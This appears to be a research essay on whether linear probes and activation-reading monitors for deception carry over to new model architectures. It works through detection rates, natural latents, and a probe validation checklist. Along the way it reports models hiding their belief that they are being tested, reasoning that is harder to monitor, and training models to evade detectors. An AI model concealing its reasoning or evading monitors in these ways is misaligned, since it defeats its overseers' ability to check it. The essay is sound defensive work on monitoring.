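Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown", hoping to make them say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. Steering made the models abstain 18 to 44 percentage points more often when their wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, but only 2 to 5 points more often when they kept giving the same wrong answer. A safety team would probably care most about these repeated, confident errors.

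### What a weaker probe costs

The drop in performance when someone carries a probe to another model can look small as an AUROC and still be expensive. Suppose a probe fitted on the new model itself would have an AUROC of 0.95, and a carried-over probe keeps 81% of its above-chance performance:

0.5 + 0.81 × (0.95 − 0.5) ≈ 0.86

To turn this into a detection rate, assume that scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then

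AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

detection rate at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.33)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and 2.33 is the threshold that only 1% of harmless requests exceed.

| Probe | AUROC | d | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the new model | 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% |
| Carried over | 0.86 | 1.56 | 22% |

If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, each probe raises about 1,000 false alarms. The fitted probe catches 50 of the harmful requests and the carried one catches 22. Lowering the carried probe's threshold until it also caught 50 would increase its false alarms to about 6,000.

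The 81% is the lowest figure from Sadeghi and Becker's tests of truthfulness and sentiment in transformers, though one of their models may be a hybrid. With their highest figure, 91%, the transferred probe would catch about 33%. Nobody has measured the loss for deception, or for transfer between a transformer and a purely recurrent model. Real scores also may not follow bell curves.

### The optimistic case

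Linear probes have already kept working through one change of architecture. According to the history in Barez and colleagues, a series of papers began popularising them in 2015, two years before transformers appeared. By 2016, other researchers had found individual neurons in recurrent networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Researchers later used probes on transformers, and more recently on Mamba, where they worked at least as well as on a similar transformer.

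There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the world can be summarised by a fairly small set of concepts, and that very different minds will settle on roughly the same ones. He makes part of the idea precise with *natural latents*. A natural latent Λ of two parts of the world, x₁ and x₂, has to meet two conditions. Given Λ, the parts tell you almost nothing more about each other:

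P(x₁, x₂ | Λ) ≈ P(x₁ | Λ) P(x₂ | Λ)

And either part alone is enough to work out Λ, at least approximately.

Suppose two people each flip the same bent coin a thousand times. The coin's bias is a natural latent of their two lists of results, because either list gives a good estimate of the bias, and someone who knew the bias could learn nothing more about one list from the other. Wentworth's main theorem is that such latents can be translated between agents that model the same data in different ways. The theorem doesn't depend on attention or recurrence, so it would apply to an architecture nobody has built.

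On this view, we should expect the matching features that Wang and colleagues found in Pythia and Mamba. Models of many designs would learn about people, money and lies because those concepts summarise so much else in the text. The concepts might reflect how humans describe the world more than how it is, but a safety monitor needs human concepts anyway.

The theorem doesn't show which concepts meet its conditions, and successful deception may not meet them. A deceiver tries to make almost everything an observer sees look as it would if the deceiver were honest, so most pieces of evidence reveal nothing on their own. The theorem also doesn't show whether a network stores a concept in its residual stream or in its memory, or whether it stores the concept along a straight line.

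### The sceptical case

These studies cover few architectures, and those are closely related. Almost all the recurrent models have residual streams, learn by gradient descent and predict the next token. The change from older recurrent networks to transformers is only one precedent, and it provides little evidence about the concepts that safety depends on. For example, finding neurons for brackets in both designs doesn't show whether a probe for deceit would work in both. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

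Existing tools also read mainly the residual stream, so they can miss information that a recurrent model stores in its state. Young's WriteSAE does read that state, but it failed on a larger model.

Similarity on common concepts is also weak evidence of similarity on rare ones. Sceptics can add that deception probes are unreliable even on transformers, where researchers have had years to improve them.

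A new architecture could also remove the best check on these probes. The detector that held up best against Cooney and colleagues' trained models read their written reasoning, and a model that reasons in vectors wouldn't produce any. Ordinary models may already be moving in this direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As this happens, tools that read activations become more necessary, but their errors also become harder to detect.

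Refitted tools will probably find familiar concepts, as the optimists argue, but the sceptics have the stronger case against relying on these tools for safety. The main reason is that deception probes have performed poorly even on the models where they should work best.

### How laboratories use the tools now

Google deploys probes to detect misuse in Gemini, and its researchers trained them on Gemini's own activations. Its interpretability team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift towards solving practical safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gives Anthropic's study of *evaluation awareness* (a model representing its situation as a test) in Claude 4.5 Sonnet as one of the examples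 that influenced him.

Anthropic has developed tools that turn activations into ordinary text. The natural language autoencoder, from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a vector from the residual stream into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description:

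h → text → ĥ

Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h, so the description has to contain information about the vector. But training doesn't require the description to be true or readable, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

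Anthropic now uses such tools in production monitors. Lindsey wrote on December 3, 2026 that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A day earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) said that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

This is roughly the weak hope in practice. These tools also depend little on convergence, because the laboratories fit each tool to the model it monitors. A natural language autoencoder would probably be fairly easy to refit on a new language model, since it starts from copies of that model and needs no labels. But it too would miss any information that a recurrent model kept in its state.

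### What to check on a new architecture

A researcher would have to find out where a new architecture stores information before trusting a probe on it. The best test is a task with a known answer, such as Hoang and colleagues' test of which position in a list held the requested key. The researcher can fit probes on the residual stream at each layer, on any recurrent state, and at each loop or refinement step if the model has them. If probes recover the answer from the state but not from the stream, a monitor on the stream alone would miss that information.

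The probe's score needs a chance baseline. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can usually separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer, shows how high a score on new examples can get by luck. A simple classifier trained on the words of the prompt is a useful second baseline. If it does as well as the probe, the test hasn't shown that the probe detects anything beyond the wording.

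Known positive cases are harder to get. For deception, they will probably have to come from models that researchers have trained to deceive, with separate evidence that the models believe the opposite of what they say. If a probe catches all of 30 known cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes around 300 cases without a miss.

The next step should be a causal test, in which the researcher removes the direction from the activations, or adds it, and compares the change in behaviour with the effect of a random direction that disturbs the model equally on neutral text. In a recurrent model, the edit may have to cover the state as well, because the state could return a removed concept to the stream at the next token. If the direction fails this test, it won't be useful for steering, though it may still be useful for monitoring.

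Finally, the researcher needs to test the probe on situations that weren't in its training data. It is better to hold back a whole kind of deception, because a random fifth of the examples would share templates and accidental patterns with the rest. The test should also include cases where honesty conflicts with obedience, with the most likely answer, or with a character the model is playing. The threshold should be set using data from ordinary use of the new model. Cooney and colleagues also recommend training models to evade the detector, which they hadn't yet done. All of this has to be repeated after any substantial further training, because in their experiments further training weakened even probes refitted afterwards.
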